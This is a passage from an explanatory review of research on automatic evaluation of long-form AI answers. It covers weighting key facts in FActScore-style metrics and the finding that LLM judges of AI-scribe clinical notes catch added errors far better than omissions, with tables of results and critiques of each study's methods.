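|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 82.6 | 82.8 | 76.6 |
| Vital precision | 72.8 | 72.2 | 48.7 |
| Nugget recall | 27.7 | 19.1 | 23.5 |
| Vital recall | 52.4 | 27.5 | 36.7 |
| Flagged: any vital claim unsupported | 45.0 | 42.2 | 89.5 |
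| Flagged: any vital nugget missing | 54.3 | 68.1 | 68.5 |

A false key fact lowers FActScore by 6 points and vital precision by 24. Answers average 22.4 claims, 4.3 of them vital, so one false vital claim should lower the scores by about 4.5 and 23 points, close to the drops observed. The drop in vital precision also suggests that GPT-4o usually labelled the altered claim vital, because otherwise that score would hardly have changed.

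Vital precision drops four times as far as FActScore, but by a rough calculation it is only about one and a half times as good at telling right answers from wrong ones, because an average of 4 claims varies more from answer to answer than an average of 22. Wanner and colleagues report averages without their spread, so the calculation assumes that claims are true or false independently, at the rates for normal answers. FActScore would then have a standard deviation of about 8 points and vital precision one of about 21, so the planted error would move FActScore by 0.7 standard deviations and vital precision by 1.1.

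Neither precision measure detects a missing key fact. An answer that lists the planets without giving their number contains nothing false, so its precision stays high. Removing the key fact even lowers the share of answers flagged for an unsupported vital claim, from 45.0% to 42.2%, because an answer that doesn't address the question has fewer vital claims to get wrong.

The omission lowers vital recall by 25 points and ordinary nugget recall by about 9. Relative to their starting values, the drops are closer, at 48% and 31%. But even normal answers contain only about half of the vital nuggets. GPT-4o drew these from source documents, which may cover points that a one-paragraph answer would reasonably leave out. Strict marking may also contribute, as Pradeep and colleagues found that language models seemed stricter than NIST's assessors in deciding whether an answer contained a nugget.

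Wanner and colleagues also calculated FActScore over the first claim, then the first two claims, and so on. For the wrong answers, the score started at around 60% and rose as true background claims followed the false answer, so the error was most visible near the beginning.

### Open-ended questions have no obvious key fact

The new measures did less well on open-ended questions.

| Measure | Normal | Missing key fact | Wrong key fact |
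|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 83.6 | 83.6 | 78.8 |
| Vital precision | 82.7 | 82.9 | 75.4 |
| Nugget recall | 24.4 | 18.6 | 23.2 |
| Vital recall | 40.9 | 29.9 | 37.9 |
| Flagged: any vital claim unsupported | 52.7 | 45.5 | 73.8 |
| Flagged: any vital nugget missing | 87.2 | 91.2 | 88.6 |

Wanner and colleagues point out that it isn't clear whether a biography's most important fact is the person's occupation, achievements or birthplace. In an average open-ended answer, GPT-4o labelled 11.3 of the 29.0 claims as vital, so the label excluded much less and correct claims again diluted the effect of a wrong key fact. Such an error lowers vital precision by 7 points, compared with 5 for FActScore.

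Averaging hides errors in longer answers, but the response-level measures have the reverse problem. They raise an alarm if even one vital item fails, so longer answers, which have more vital items, trigger more alarms. For open-ended questions, the recall alarm flags 87.2% of normal answers and only 91.2% of those with a deliberate omission, which makes it nearly useless.

### Weaknesses of the test

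The precision alarm flags 89.5% of the wrong single-answer replies, but it also flags 45.0% of normal replies. If 100 of 1,000 answers contained a false key fact, the alarm would flag about 90 of them and 405 of the other 900 at these rates. Only 18% of the flagged answers would then contain a false key fact.

However, some of the 45.0% are probably real errors, because GPT-4o makes mistakes and "normal" means only that nobody altered the answer. In the normal single-answer replies, the sources supported 73% of the vital claims but roughly 85% of the others. Perhaps GPT-4o gets key facts wrong more often than background facts, or perhaps the supplied documents are less likely to confirm the key facts. People would have to check a sample of the flagged answers to find out.

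Some of the altered answers also contradict themselves. The wrong version about Geronimo calls him Sioux but, in the same sentence, places him in a band of the Chiricahua Apache. A program that simply searches for the correct answer, like the one in the trivia study by Thakur and colleagues, would find the word "Apache" and accept this version. Wanner and colleagues acknowledge such contradictions and argue that users pay most attention to the first answer they read, but they don't test this.

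Deletions can also fail. In the worked example in the prompt for the missing versions, which asks whether air is denser than water vapour, the altered answer drops the opening statement that it is, but a later sentence still gives the same conclusion. If GPT-4o copied this pattern, some "missing" answers still contain the key fact, and it was correct that their recall scores did not fall. Other deletions removed too much. The "missing" single-answer replies had on average 5.5 fewer claims than the normal ones, so part of the fall in recall may come from the loss of background information.

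The planted errors also come unusually early. GPT-4o was instructed that the change would probably be in the first sentence, whereas Min and colleagues found that models' natural errors in biographies become more common later on. A measure that succeeds on VITALERRORS might do worse on errors that models make unprompted.

A more basic problem is that the same model, GPT-4o, wrote the answers, chose which fact to remove or falsify, labelled the vital claims and checked them against the sources. If it wrongly rates a detail as central, it will remove or falsify that detail and also label it vital, so the measure will appear to work. The results therefore show that GPT-4o rates importance fairly consistently, but not that its ratings match readers'. Wanner and colleagues saw no reason to expect different results from another model, so they didn't test one.

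Even GPT-4o does not always label claims consistently. One question asked who wrote "I Wanna Dance with Somebody", and the normal answer correctly named George Merrill and Shannon Rubicam. GPT-4o labelled those two names "vital" and the claim that the pair wrote the song for Whitney Houston "okay". In the wrong version, which named two other songwriters, it labelled four claims "vital": the two names, the claim about Houston, and a claim that the duo wrote the song. If the checker rejected only the two false names, vital precision would be 2/4, or 50%. With the labels from the normal version, only the two names would be vital, and precision would be zero.

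The study also doesn't include a judge that reads the whole answer and gives one overall score. Such a judge might reject the answer for "nine planets" alone, since it doesn't have to average 22 verdicts. The results show that equal weighting hides key errors in claim-by-claim grading, but not how often a single overall score hides them too.

### Where else the weights could come from

The VITAL measures give vital claims equal weight and all other claims none. Wanner and colleagues say it is unclear where finer weights should come from, and suggest that they would have to reflect users' preferences and might vary with the type of question. They tried weights that decline steadily down GPT-4o's ranking, but these separated the three versions less sharply than the response-level measures did. If the weights for 22 claims ran from 22 down to 1, the top claim would carry 22/253, or 8.7%, of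 the total weight. This is about twice its share under equal weighting, but still a small part of the score.

In later work, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, had a language model rate each reference fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience. They rescale each rating to run from 0 to 1 and combine the two:

importance = α × (relevance − 1)/4 + β × (salience − 1)/4

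Weighted recall is then the total importance of the facts an answer covers, divided by the total importance of all the reference facts. With α and β both set to 1, as in the combined score, a fact rated 5 on both scales has an importance of 2, and a fact rated 3 on both has an importance of 1. The prompt describes a salience of 5 as essential and a salience of 3 as useful but not central, so an essential fact counts only twice as much as a useful one. If a question has one essential fact and eight useful ones, an answer that omits only the essential fact still scores 8/10, down from 8/9 under equal weights, even though it leaves out the main point.

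Jafari and colleagues tested six models on biographies and two other sets of long-form questions. They used the importance scores to select the top fact, the top five or the full list, and found that models covered the most important facts more reliably than the full list. They favour the combined score partly because it gave the most robust recall across models and datasets. However, the facts that models cover well aren't necessarily the ones readers need.

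The absolute figures that Jafari and colleagues report may also be unreliable. They measured a precision of only 14% for the best model's biographies, although human reviewers had found that Wikipedia supported 58% of the claims in ChatGPT's biographies of the same 183 people. The automatic search may have retrieved too little evidence, which would also make the reference facts incomplete. The paper concludes that models do much better on precision than on recall, but on LongFact, one of its three datasets, three of the six models had higher recall.

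*MAD-Fact* (2025) describes a pyramid that uses models instead of people. Several strong models each write a reference answer, a program splits these into claims and merges the duplicates, and claims that more models mention get more weight. This avoids asking any single model what is important. But a trivial detail that most models routinely include, such as the release date in Xie and colleagues' example, will end up near the top of the pyramid.

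## Missing findings in AI-written clinical notes

A patient mentions an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin, but the note of the consultation leaves it out. Checking the note claim by claim would turn up no errors, because everything in it is true. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges notice such gaps. The judges were good at detecting when the team had added or altered facts, but little better than chance at detecting when it had removed them.

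Ambient AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft a note for a clinician to sign. A judge checking the note against the transcript must identify anything wrong or missing. It has no reference answer, unlike the Databricks judge that supposedly penalised trivial omissions.

Fox and colleagues did the study at Composo, which sells businesses tools for evaluating AI output. Fox is its chief executive, and healthcare is one of its target markets, according to Maginative's *Composo Secures $2M to Help Enterprises Evaluate AI Applications*. The team therefore has a commercial interest in the subject, and it designed one of the methods it recommends. It discloses this and has released its test pairs, prompts and verdicts. One of the judges that did badly is Composo's own.

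Fox and colleagues cite published audits that attribute 54% to 86% of AI scribe errors to omissions. In a companion study, *One note in three* (2026), they checked 565 notes from three commercial scribes and found at least one error in 31.3% of them, but only 23.1% of the errors were omissions. Different reviewing standards could explain much of that gap. When the team had one model review 1,295 suspected errors under two instructions, the model upheld 9.3% under the strict instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one.

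### Pairs of notes that differ by one fact

A clinician's own note can't reliably show what an AI-written note has left out, because it may have gaps too. Fox and colleagues had a model compare 98 clinicians' notes with their transcripts, and the model found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The average was 10.7 per note in one public collection and 7.1 in the other. Many of these notes are deliberately terse and the model applied a strict standard, so the discrepancies don't necessarily mean the clinicians did a bad job.

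The team built its answer key from the transcripts instead:

1. A model lists the facts in a transcript without seeing any note, and three further model calls check the list for unsupported facts, trivia and outside information.
2. A model corrects the existing note against the list, which produces the "clean" note.
3. A model finds every place where the clean note states a particular fact.
4. The team deletes the fact, either everywhere or only from its main location.
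5. Models from two different families check that the right text has gone and that the note still reads naturally.

For 27 consultations, human authors had already listed the important facts, and the model's lists contained 646 of their 650.

Deleting a fact proved harder than listing it, because clinical notes repeat themselves. The clean notes stated 32% of the facts in more than one place. Of 126 attempts to remove a fact completely, 55 failed the checks, mostly because some trace survived or the note looked visibly cut. The team discarded the failures but also made partial removals on purpose, which gave three levels of surviving text:

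- After a complete removal, the fact appears nowhere in the note.
- A fragment trace leaves part of the original statement or something right beside it.
- A restatement trace leaves a second full statement of the fact elsewhere. In one pair, an abnormal finding disappears from the examination section, but the doctor's impression still cites it.

The finished benchmark has 500 pairs, each with a clean note and a copy containing one planted error. The error is an omission in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in 202. The main tests used 495 pairs, 293 of them omissions, built from 112 clean notes. The planted errors are cleaner than real ones, since a real note often has several faults.

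### Grading how much an omission matters

Each fact also has a severity grade. Getting a critical fact wrong, such as a drug allergy, could change what a clinician does or put the patient at risk. Losing a supporting fact, such as a patient's occupation when no immediate action depends on it, weakens the record but probably doesn't change what happens next. Peripheral facts, such as small talk, have no plausible clinical consequence.

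Two frontier models independently assigned these grades to 171 details and agreed 66% of the time, only slightly more than the roughly 59% expected by chance (Cohen's kappa 0.177). Their disagreements were mostly in one direction, with one model calling critical 37 of the 52 details that the other called supporting.

Fox and colleagues then wrote a rubric with definitions, examples and an ordered list of questions. Graders ask whether a competent family doctor would act differently if the error stood, then whether the error would remove a safety net or create a hidden risk. If the answer to either is yes, the fact is critical. Two graders using the rubric agreed on about 86% of 683 details (kappa 0.662).

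The team cautions that the rubric was not the only change. The original graders were successive versions of one model, while the later pair came from different families and graded different details. When the team used the rubric with the harder original design, kappa was 0.50 to 0.56, so easier items explain part of the improvement but probably not most of it. A cleaner experiment would have the same two models grade the same details with and without the rubric.

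Two graders can also agree with each other and both be wrong. With the rubric, one model family graded more harshly, calling 64% of details critical instead of 51%. A physician on the team, grading blind, matched the benchmark's grade on 14 of 20 facts. An outside clinician matched the rubric's grade on 9 of 12 errors from the companion study. No disagreement exceeded one grade, but this is a weak test because the scale has only three grades.

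The low agreement without a rubric is a problem for any prompt that asks whether "anything important" is missing, because different models may judge importance quite differently when given the same instruction.

### Eight judges and one blind spot

There were eight judges, one for each combination of three two-way choices. Each judge was prompted to check either only whether the transcript supports everything in the note, or also whether anything important is missing. It gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10. It answered either once or eight times, with the eight results averaged after limiting extreme values. All the judges ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with no step-by-step reasoning.

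The main measure is paired discrimination, the share of pairs in which the flawed note scores below its clean twin, with ties counting as half:

D = (pairs with the flawed note lower + ½ × ties) / all pairs

A judge that guesses gets 0.5. The last two columns show how often each judge flagged a note when it saw only that note.

| What the judge checks | Answer | Calls | D, added or altered facts | D, omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged |
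|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support only | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support and omissions | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and omissions | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support only | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support only | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
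| Support and omissions | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and omissions | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Paired discrimination was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Half of the prompts never mention omissions, so poor results from those judges were expected. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that calibrating a judge can't add a criterion missing from its rubric. But even the four judges that were asked about missing information reached only 0.54 to 0.63 on omissions.

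The best of the eight judges scored the clean note higher in 43% of the omission pairs, gave equal scores in 41% and scored the note with the omission higher in the remaining 16%. These results overstate how well it would work in practice, where there is no clean version to compare with. When it judged notes singly, it flagged 8.3% of those with an omission and 6.5% of the clean ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

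The judge's paired discrimination was 0.683 for critical omissions, 0.586 for supporting ones and 0.568 for peripheral ones. Some of this pattern might come from how much text remained after each omission, since the judge scored 0.690 on complete removals, 0.607 on fragment traces and 0.526 on restatement traces, and the three severity grades contain different mixtures of these types. The last column below shows what the judge would score on each grade if only the remaining text mattered.

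| Severity | Omissions | D observed | D expected from surviving text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 151 | 0.683 | 0.64 |
| Supporting | 103 | 0.586 | 0.61 |
| Peripheral | 39 | 0.568 | 0.66 |

Severity therefore seems to matter in its own right, although 39 peripheral omissions are too few for a precise estimate. These figures don't show whether the judge notices important gaps more often, or notices many gaps and lowers the score only for important ones. A score near 0.5 for peripheral omissions isn't necessarily a fault, because a sensible judge might ignore them.

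The 0.683 for critical omissions is harder to excuse because paired discrimination counts any drop in score, however small. A judge that noticed a missing allergy but gave it a tenth of the proper weight could still get the pair right, so the result points mainly to judges failing to notice omissions. Some ties could still come from judges noticing an omission but giving it too little weight, since each answer is a whole number and a very small penalty would be rounded away.

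When the team ran two of the designs on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, they again scored higher on added or altered facts (0.95 and 0.96) than on omissions (0.55 and 0.68). One of the Gemini judges did better on single notes than any of the eight GPT-5.4 judges, flagging about 20% of notes with omissions and under 4% of clean ones. How much a judge misses on single notes therefore depends on the model. The best of the eight designs also scored 0.827 on errors that physicians had labelled in a separate dataset, but that dataset contains no omissions.

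### Why a gap might be hard to see

A judge can check an invented symptom by comparing the sentence that mentions it with the transcript, but a missing symptom leaves no sentence in the note to check. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) studied this difference outside medicine in *AbsenceBench*. They removed about 10% of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes, showed 14 models the original and shortened versions, and asked which lines were missing, a task that a simple program could do perfectly.

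When asked to find lines removed from poems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.5%, Llama 4 Maverick 32.8% and GPT-4.1-mini 30.2% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed lines and wrongly listed ones. All three models scored about 99.5% when asked to find lines from Harry Potter inserted into the poems.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on relevant parts of the text as it processes each word. A deleted line has no position in the shortened text, so the model has nothing to attend to. To test this, they put a marker wherever a line was missing. Average scores across the three kinds of text rose from 66.9% to 83.3% for Claude, from 40.2% to 62.1% for Llama and from 35.5% to 52.1% for GPT-4.1-mini.

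The result fits the attention account but doesn't establish it. A marker also shows where the gaps are and how many there are, which would help whatever the cause. Attention alone also doesn't explain why Claude scored 91.4% on number sequences and 35.7% on code. Markers can't help a model judging clinical notes, because placing them requires knowing what is missing.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the same asymmetry when models reviewed answer keys. The models detected wrongly included answers 6 to 7 times as often as missing ones. Subtracting false alarms narrowed the gap, leaving detection rates of 0.30 for wrongly included answers and 0.09 for missing ones.

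People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of both planted omissions and objective errors. The task was different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Remedies that mostly produce more complaints

A judge can catch more omissions simply by flagging more notes. In the table above, adding omissions to the one-call yes/no prompt raised detection from 9.6% to 40.3%, but it also raised the share of clean notes flagged from 8.9% to 31.8%. The judge did not become much better at telling notes with omissions from clean ones.

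Rewording the prompt helped a little in one case. The prompt for Composo's production judge said that omissions are not errors. Deleting that line did not improve paired discrimination, which went from 0.518 to 0.505. Replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised paired discrimination to 0.556 and detection from 16.4% to 25.6%, while false alarms stayed at 12.1%. The judge still missed about three-quarters of the notes with omissions.

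Asking the judge eight times and averaging its answers raised paired discrimination by 0.01 to 0.05. Averaging reduces random variation between answers, but it can't recover a fact that the judge misses nearly every time.

The team also tried GEPA, a method in which one model reads a judge's mistakes and rewrites the judge's prompt. They used 45 consultations to suggest changes, 20 to choose among them and 47 for a final test. The best new prompt for checking individual facts gained 5.2 percentage points on the 20 consultations used for choosing but lost 2.3 on the final test. The best new prompt for judging whole notes gained 0.4 points on the final test, far less than the judge's ordinary variation between runs.

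DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, reached similar conclusions about medical chatbots. They used three models and three kinds of rubric to judge whether answers to patients' questions were complete. Excluding a circular comparison, the chance that a complete answer outscored an incomplete one (the area under the curve, or AUC) ranged from 0.49 to 0.66. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have had to review at least 90% of all the answers.

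Giving the judges worked examples made them flag far more answers. The team concludes that the examples lowered the threshold for flagging without improving discrimination, but its results are more mixed. The AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.63 for one Llama judge and fell from 0.66 to 0.62 for the best GPT-5 Mini judge.

DeLucia and colleagues also examined why judges missed omissions that clinicians had identified. In 49% to 77% of these misses, depending on the rubric, the judge's explanation showed no awareness of the problem (a detection failure). For the simplest rubric, worked examples cut that share from 77.0% to 49.9%, but the share of misses in which the judge noticed the gap and dismissed it (a weighting failure) rose by 27.3 percentage points.

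The judges also gave too much weight to missing information. Between 50% and 81% of their false alarms concerned information that the clinicians considered non-essential. Even when judge and clinician agreed that an answer was incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time. For an answer about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge flagged the lack of a list of conditions that make exercise unsafe.

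These explanations deserve some caution because GPT-5 Mini, one of the judges under test, also sorted the disagreements into categories. For one of the two datasets, the "clinician" verdicts came from GPT-4.1 applying criteria that clinicians had written. The study also didn't include added errors for comparison, so it supports the finding that judges assess completeness poorly but doesn't test whether they do better on false statements.

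### Listing the facts before checking them

Fox and colleagues had built the benchmark by listing the facts and looking for each one, not by asking "is anything missing?", so they tried the same procedure for judging. One model lists the facts in the transcript, about 39 per note, without access to the note. Another model then marks each fact as present in the note or absent from it. This gives the judge specific facts to search for instead of one open question.

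On 131 omission pairs from the final-test consultations, this pipeline averaged 0.786 over three runs, while the best of the eight judges ranged from 0.531 to 0.649. In a further experiment, the ordinary judge, which made one call and gave one overall score, scored 0.570, and adding a similar list of facts to its prompt raised that to 0.634. The list accounts for about 30% of the improvement from 0.570 to 0.786, and most of the rest seems to come from requiring a separate verdict on each fact.

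Extra reasoning does not explain the whole gain. The ordinary judge reached 0.670 with a generous reasoning budget and 0.699 when it was also given the list. Both figures are below the pipeline's, even though the pipeline did its checking without reasoning.

The pipeline repeats the method that produced the answer key, and the same model listed the facts in both, which may have inflated its score. However, a cruder program with different prompts and a different model listing the facts scored 0.801 on the same pairs. A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, and agreed with the pipeline every time. The physician did not know which system had given which verdict, but was an author of the study.

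The list can also omit facts, and nobody will look for the ones it omits. This could be a serious problem in other settings, because Chen and colleagues found that models are much better at judging whether an item belongs in a set than at writing out the whole set, and that most of their errors are omissions. In the clinical study, listing is easier because the transcript contains all the facts, and the high recovery rate on human-written lists suggests that few important ones were lost.

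### Turning separate verdicts into a warning

Checking notes against a complete list of facts gives minor details too much weight. The cruder program looked for about 62 facts per consultation and flagged any note that didn't fully cover all of them. It flagged 98.7% of the clean notes, because a sensible note leaves out many minor details.

Averaging has the opposite fault and misses most omissions. Clean notes had an average coverage of 0.953, and notes with an omission had 0.929. One missing fact among about 38 hardly changes the average, just as one false claim hardly changed FActScore. The pipeline gave critical facts a weight of 4, supporting facts 2 and peripheral facts 1, but this did not solve the problem. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 2.1% of clean notes, the weighted average caught only 7.6% of the notes with omissions.

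Fox and colleagues then tried a simpler rule, which flags a note if any critical fact is absent. Applied to the same verdicts on individual facts, it caught 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate, so the whole gain came from better weighting. The team devised the rule after seeing these results, but it did at least as well on the other omission pairs.

The rule depends heavily on the severity grades. If it also counts supporting facts, it catches 59.0% of notes with omissions but flags 35.7% of clean ones. Too many facts may be labeled "critical". When the physician author regraded ten of the facts behind the flags, he or she judged only one critical at first and six after a second look with more context, but considered all ten clinically material.

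### Two methods that work, up to a point

The second successful method uses a single prompt, which won an early GEPA search. It told the judge to mentally list the important facts and then check the note for each one. The prompt did poorly at first because the judge had no room to reason. With that room, the judge usually gave clean notes exactly 10 out of 10, so the team could flag any note that scored lower.

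| | Pipeline, flag if a critical fact is absent | Single prompt, flag if the score is below 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with omissions flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Clean notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Notes with critical omissions flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| D, omissions | 0.795 | 0.670 |
| D, added or altered facts | 0.661 | 0.978 |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |

The single prompt catches more omissions at about a tenth of the pipeline's cost. The pipeline raises fewer false alarms and identifies the missing fact, so a clinician can check one detail instead of rereading the note. Neither method can simply be adjusted to match the other. Most of the notes that the single prompt catches score 9, so lowering its threshold by one point cuts detection to 14.3%.

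The pipeline is also poor at spotting invented facts, because a note can contain them and still include every item on the pipeline's list. It needs a second judge to check that the transcript supports the note. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) found a related limit in rubrics for medical answers, where adding criteria helped expose hallucinations only if the new criteria were useful for telling good answers from bad.

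Fox and colleagues present the two methods as independent evidence for listing facts first. The evidence from the single prompt is weaker, because an ordinary prompt with the same reasoning budget and no instruction to list facts did about as well in paired discrimination (0.670, against 0.669 for the single prompt on the same pairs). The single prompt's advantage is that it gives clean notes a perfect score, but the team didn't test whether the ordinary prompt would too.

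The thresholds also failed on 261 notes from real scribes. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of notes with a known omission and 22.4% of notes in which the earlier review found no errors. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. Some of these apparent false alarms may be omissions that the review missed. After the team reset the single prompt's threshold, the prompt caught 32.2% of notes with a known omission, with a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. The team did not reset the pipeline's threshold.

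### Facts that the note states twice

Both methods fail when a note omits the main statement of a fact but mentions the fact elsewhere. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 notes of this kind. The single prompt flagged 4 (7.0%), about the same as its false-alarm rate on clean notes.

It is debatable whether the judges should have flagged more omissions. In 55 of the benchmark's 61 restatement pairs, the surviving statement was under a different heading, so a doctor who looked only in the usual place would miss it. But in 37 of the 61, it was in the assessment or plan, where someone reading the whole note would probably find it.

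The prompts also make this result more likely. The basic version of the pipeline tells the judge to count a fact as present even if it appears in an unexpected section, and the single prompt tells the judge not to penalise a note for recording a fact only once. A judge that follows these instructions will usually pass such a note. Fox and colleagues propose checking each section separately, so that an allergy mentioned only in the plan would count as missing from the patient's history, but haven't yet tested this.

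## Whether models know what readers consider important

Telling a judge to give important facts more weight only works if it can identify which facts are important. Xie and colleagues left that decision to the judge, and Wanner and colleagues left it to GPT-4o. Without a rubric, two frontier models agreed on the severity of clinical details only slightly more often than chance. Trienes and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, tested this ability by recording what models left out of a summary as the length limit shrank. The models' ratings of importance matched their own summaries weakly and experts' opinions moderately at best. But the experts also disagreed with each other, in some fields so much that there was hardly a common standard to match.

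### Shrinking the summary

A model can include most of a short abstract in a 200-word summary, but it has to select what to keep when the limit is 10 words. Trienes and colleagues assume that a competent model drops the least important information first, so they take whatever remains in the shortest summaries to be what the model treats as most important.

They tracked this with general questions that most documents of one kind answer, such as "What was the main intervention used in the study?" for clinical trials. The method has five steps:

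1. Each model summarises every document in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words.
2. GPT-4o reads sample summaries and writes questions that they answer. A program groups questions that ask for the same thing, and the researchers merge overlapping groups by hand.
3. Llama 3.1 8B answers each question from the full document and splits its answer into claims.
4. A small checking model decides whether each summary supports each claim.
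5. The researchers average the results over all the documents that answer the question.

The share of claims that a summary supports is its answerability score for that question:

f(t, s) = (1 / |Aₜ|) × Σ e(a, s)

Here t is the question, s is the summary, and |Aₜ| is the number of claims in the full answer. For each claim a, e(a, s) is 1 if the summary supports it and 0 if not.

For example, an invented trial of a migraine drug has the 10-word summary "A new drug reduced headache days in adults with migraine." The full answer about the patients contains two claims: that they were adults and that they had migraine. The full answer about the main result contains four: that headache days fell with the drug, how much they fell, how much they fell with placebo, and that the difference was statistically significant.

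| Question | Claims | 10 words | 50 words | 200 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who were the patients? | 2 | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/2 = 1.00 |
| What was the main result? | 4 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 4/4 = 1.00 |
| What were the side effects? | 2 | 0/2 = 0.00 | 0/2 = 0.00 | 1/2 = 0.50 |

These scores suggest that the model treats the patients as most important and the side effects as least important, but they can understate the importance it gives to a question with a long, detailed answer. The formula weights all claims equally, as FActScore does. The 10-word summary, for example, gives the main result but scores only 0.25 because the full answer adds three details.

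Trienes and colleagues tested 13 models, the newest from August 2024, on four kinds of document. They included unusual material, such as the related-work sections of research papers, because the models had probably seen few summaries of it in training.

| Documents | Number | Average words | Questions | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts of clinical trials | 200 | 290 | 21 | 3 |
| Related-work sections, language technology | 185 | 459 | 14 | 5 |
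| Discussion sections, astrophysics | 106 | 703 | 13 | 5 |
| Meeting transcripts | 90 | 10,837 | 10 | 5 |

Of the 18 experts, those for the trials were physicians and most of the others were graduate students. They imagined writing a short summary for a typical reader in the field and rated each question's importance from 1 to 5. The models received nearly the same instructions and rated the questions five times, in a different order each time.

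### Stable summaries, unstable ratings

The models dropped information in a clear order as the summaries got shorter. For clinical trials, even the 10-word summaries tended to cover the study's focus and the condition treated, while the study design and statistical significance appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. The order did not depend only on how common a topic was. For example, only 26% of the abstracts reported adverse effects, but the summaries of those abstracts mentioned them fairly consistently.

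The table gives rank correlations, averaged over the four kinds of document. "Behaviour" means the order of importance implied by a model's summaries.

| Comparison | Average over models | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, one run against another | 0.98 | 0.99 (several) |
| Stated ratings, one run against another | 0.45 | 0.76 (GPT-4o) |
| Stated ratings against the model's own behaviour | 0.33 | 0.56 (GPT-4o-mini) |
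| Stated ratings against experts | 0.32 | 0.53 (GPT-4o) |
| Behaviour against experts | 0.24 | 0.35 (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Trienes and colleagues take the 0.98 as evidence that models apply a strong and consistent sense of importance. A baseline that filled its summaries with random text from the document scored 0.92, which weakens that evidence. Averaging over 90 to 200 documents removes most of the variation between runs, and some questions are probably easy to answer from almost any part of a document.

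A stricter test is whether two summaries by the same model include the same individual claims. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored about 0.80 for clinical trials and 0.75 for the other documents. So their choices are consistent, though less than one would expect from the 0.98 figure.

The stated ratings were much less stable. Even GPT-4o, which supplied the "vital" labels in VITALERRORS, had a correlation of only 0.76 between its own runs. This instability explains part of the mismatch between ratings and behaviour, because two noisy measures can't correlate perfectly even if they reflect the same preferences. A standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two consistencies. For GPT-4o-mini, this gives

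0.56 / √(0.73 × 0.98) ≈ 0.66

A perfect match would give 1, so a substantial gap would remain even without the noise.

In the clinical trials, for example, all three physicians gave the maximum rating of 5 to the question about significant statistical results. The models' stated rating was 4.0, but their summaries implied a rating of only 2.5. The physicians rated the study's implications and recommendations 2.0 on average, while the models' stated rating was 3.6 and their summaries implied 4.6. One physician thought readers should work out the implications for themselves.

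Part of this contrast may arise because all claims are weighted equally. A full answer about statistical results contains many numbers, so a summary that reports only the main one gets a low score, whereas a recommendation often fits in a single sentence.

Because of the gap between ratings and behaviour, asking a model judge which facts are critical may not reveal which facts will affect its score. This is an inference from a different task, since the models in this experiment wrote summaries and rated questions but did not grade texts. A judge's overall score might follow its stated priorities more closely than its summaries do.

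### Summaries barely closer to experts than random text

The last row of the table is more worrying than the paper suggests. The models' behaviour had an average agreement of 0.24 with the experts, compared with 0.22 for the random baseline. The models had a clear advantage only on meetings, where four of them scored between 0.51 and 0.59 and the baseline scored 0.16. On the other three kinds of document, GPT-4o and the random baseline both averaged 0.24.

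One possible reason is that Trienes and colleagues used the 200-word summaries for this comparison. The average trial abstract has only 290 words, so a model could keep about two-thirds of it and had few choices to make. With a meeting transcript of nearly 11,000 words, it had to leave out almost everything. But this can't be the full explanation, because the team also tried shorter summaries, which matched the experts no better.

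### When the experts disagree

A correlation of 0.53 with people should be compared with the experts' correlations with each other, which ranged from 0.60 for meetings down to 0.16 for astrophysics.

If people disagree, no ranking can match all of them. For n experts whose average correlation with each other is r, the highest average correlation that any ranking could have with them is

√((1 + (n − 1)r) / n)

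For astrophysics, with five experts and r = 0.16, the limit is √(1.64/5), or about 0.57. The last column below gives the limit for each field, calculated with the same formula.

| Documents | Experts with each other | GPT-4o's ratings with experts | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Clinical trials | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Related-work sections | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
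| Astrophysics discussions | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.57 |

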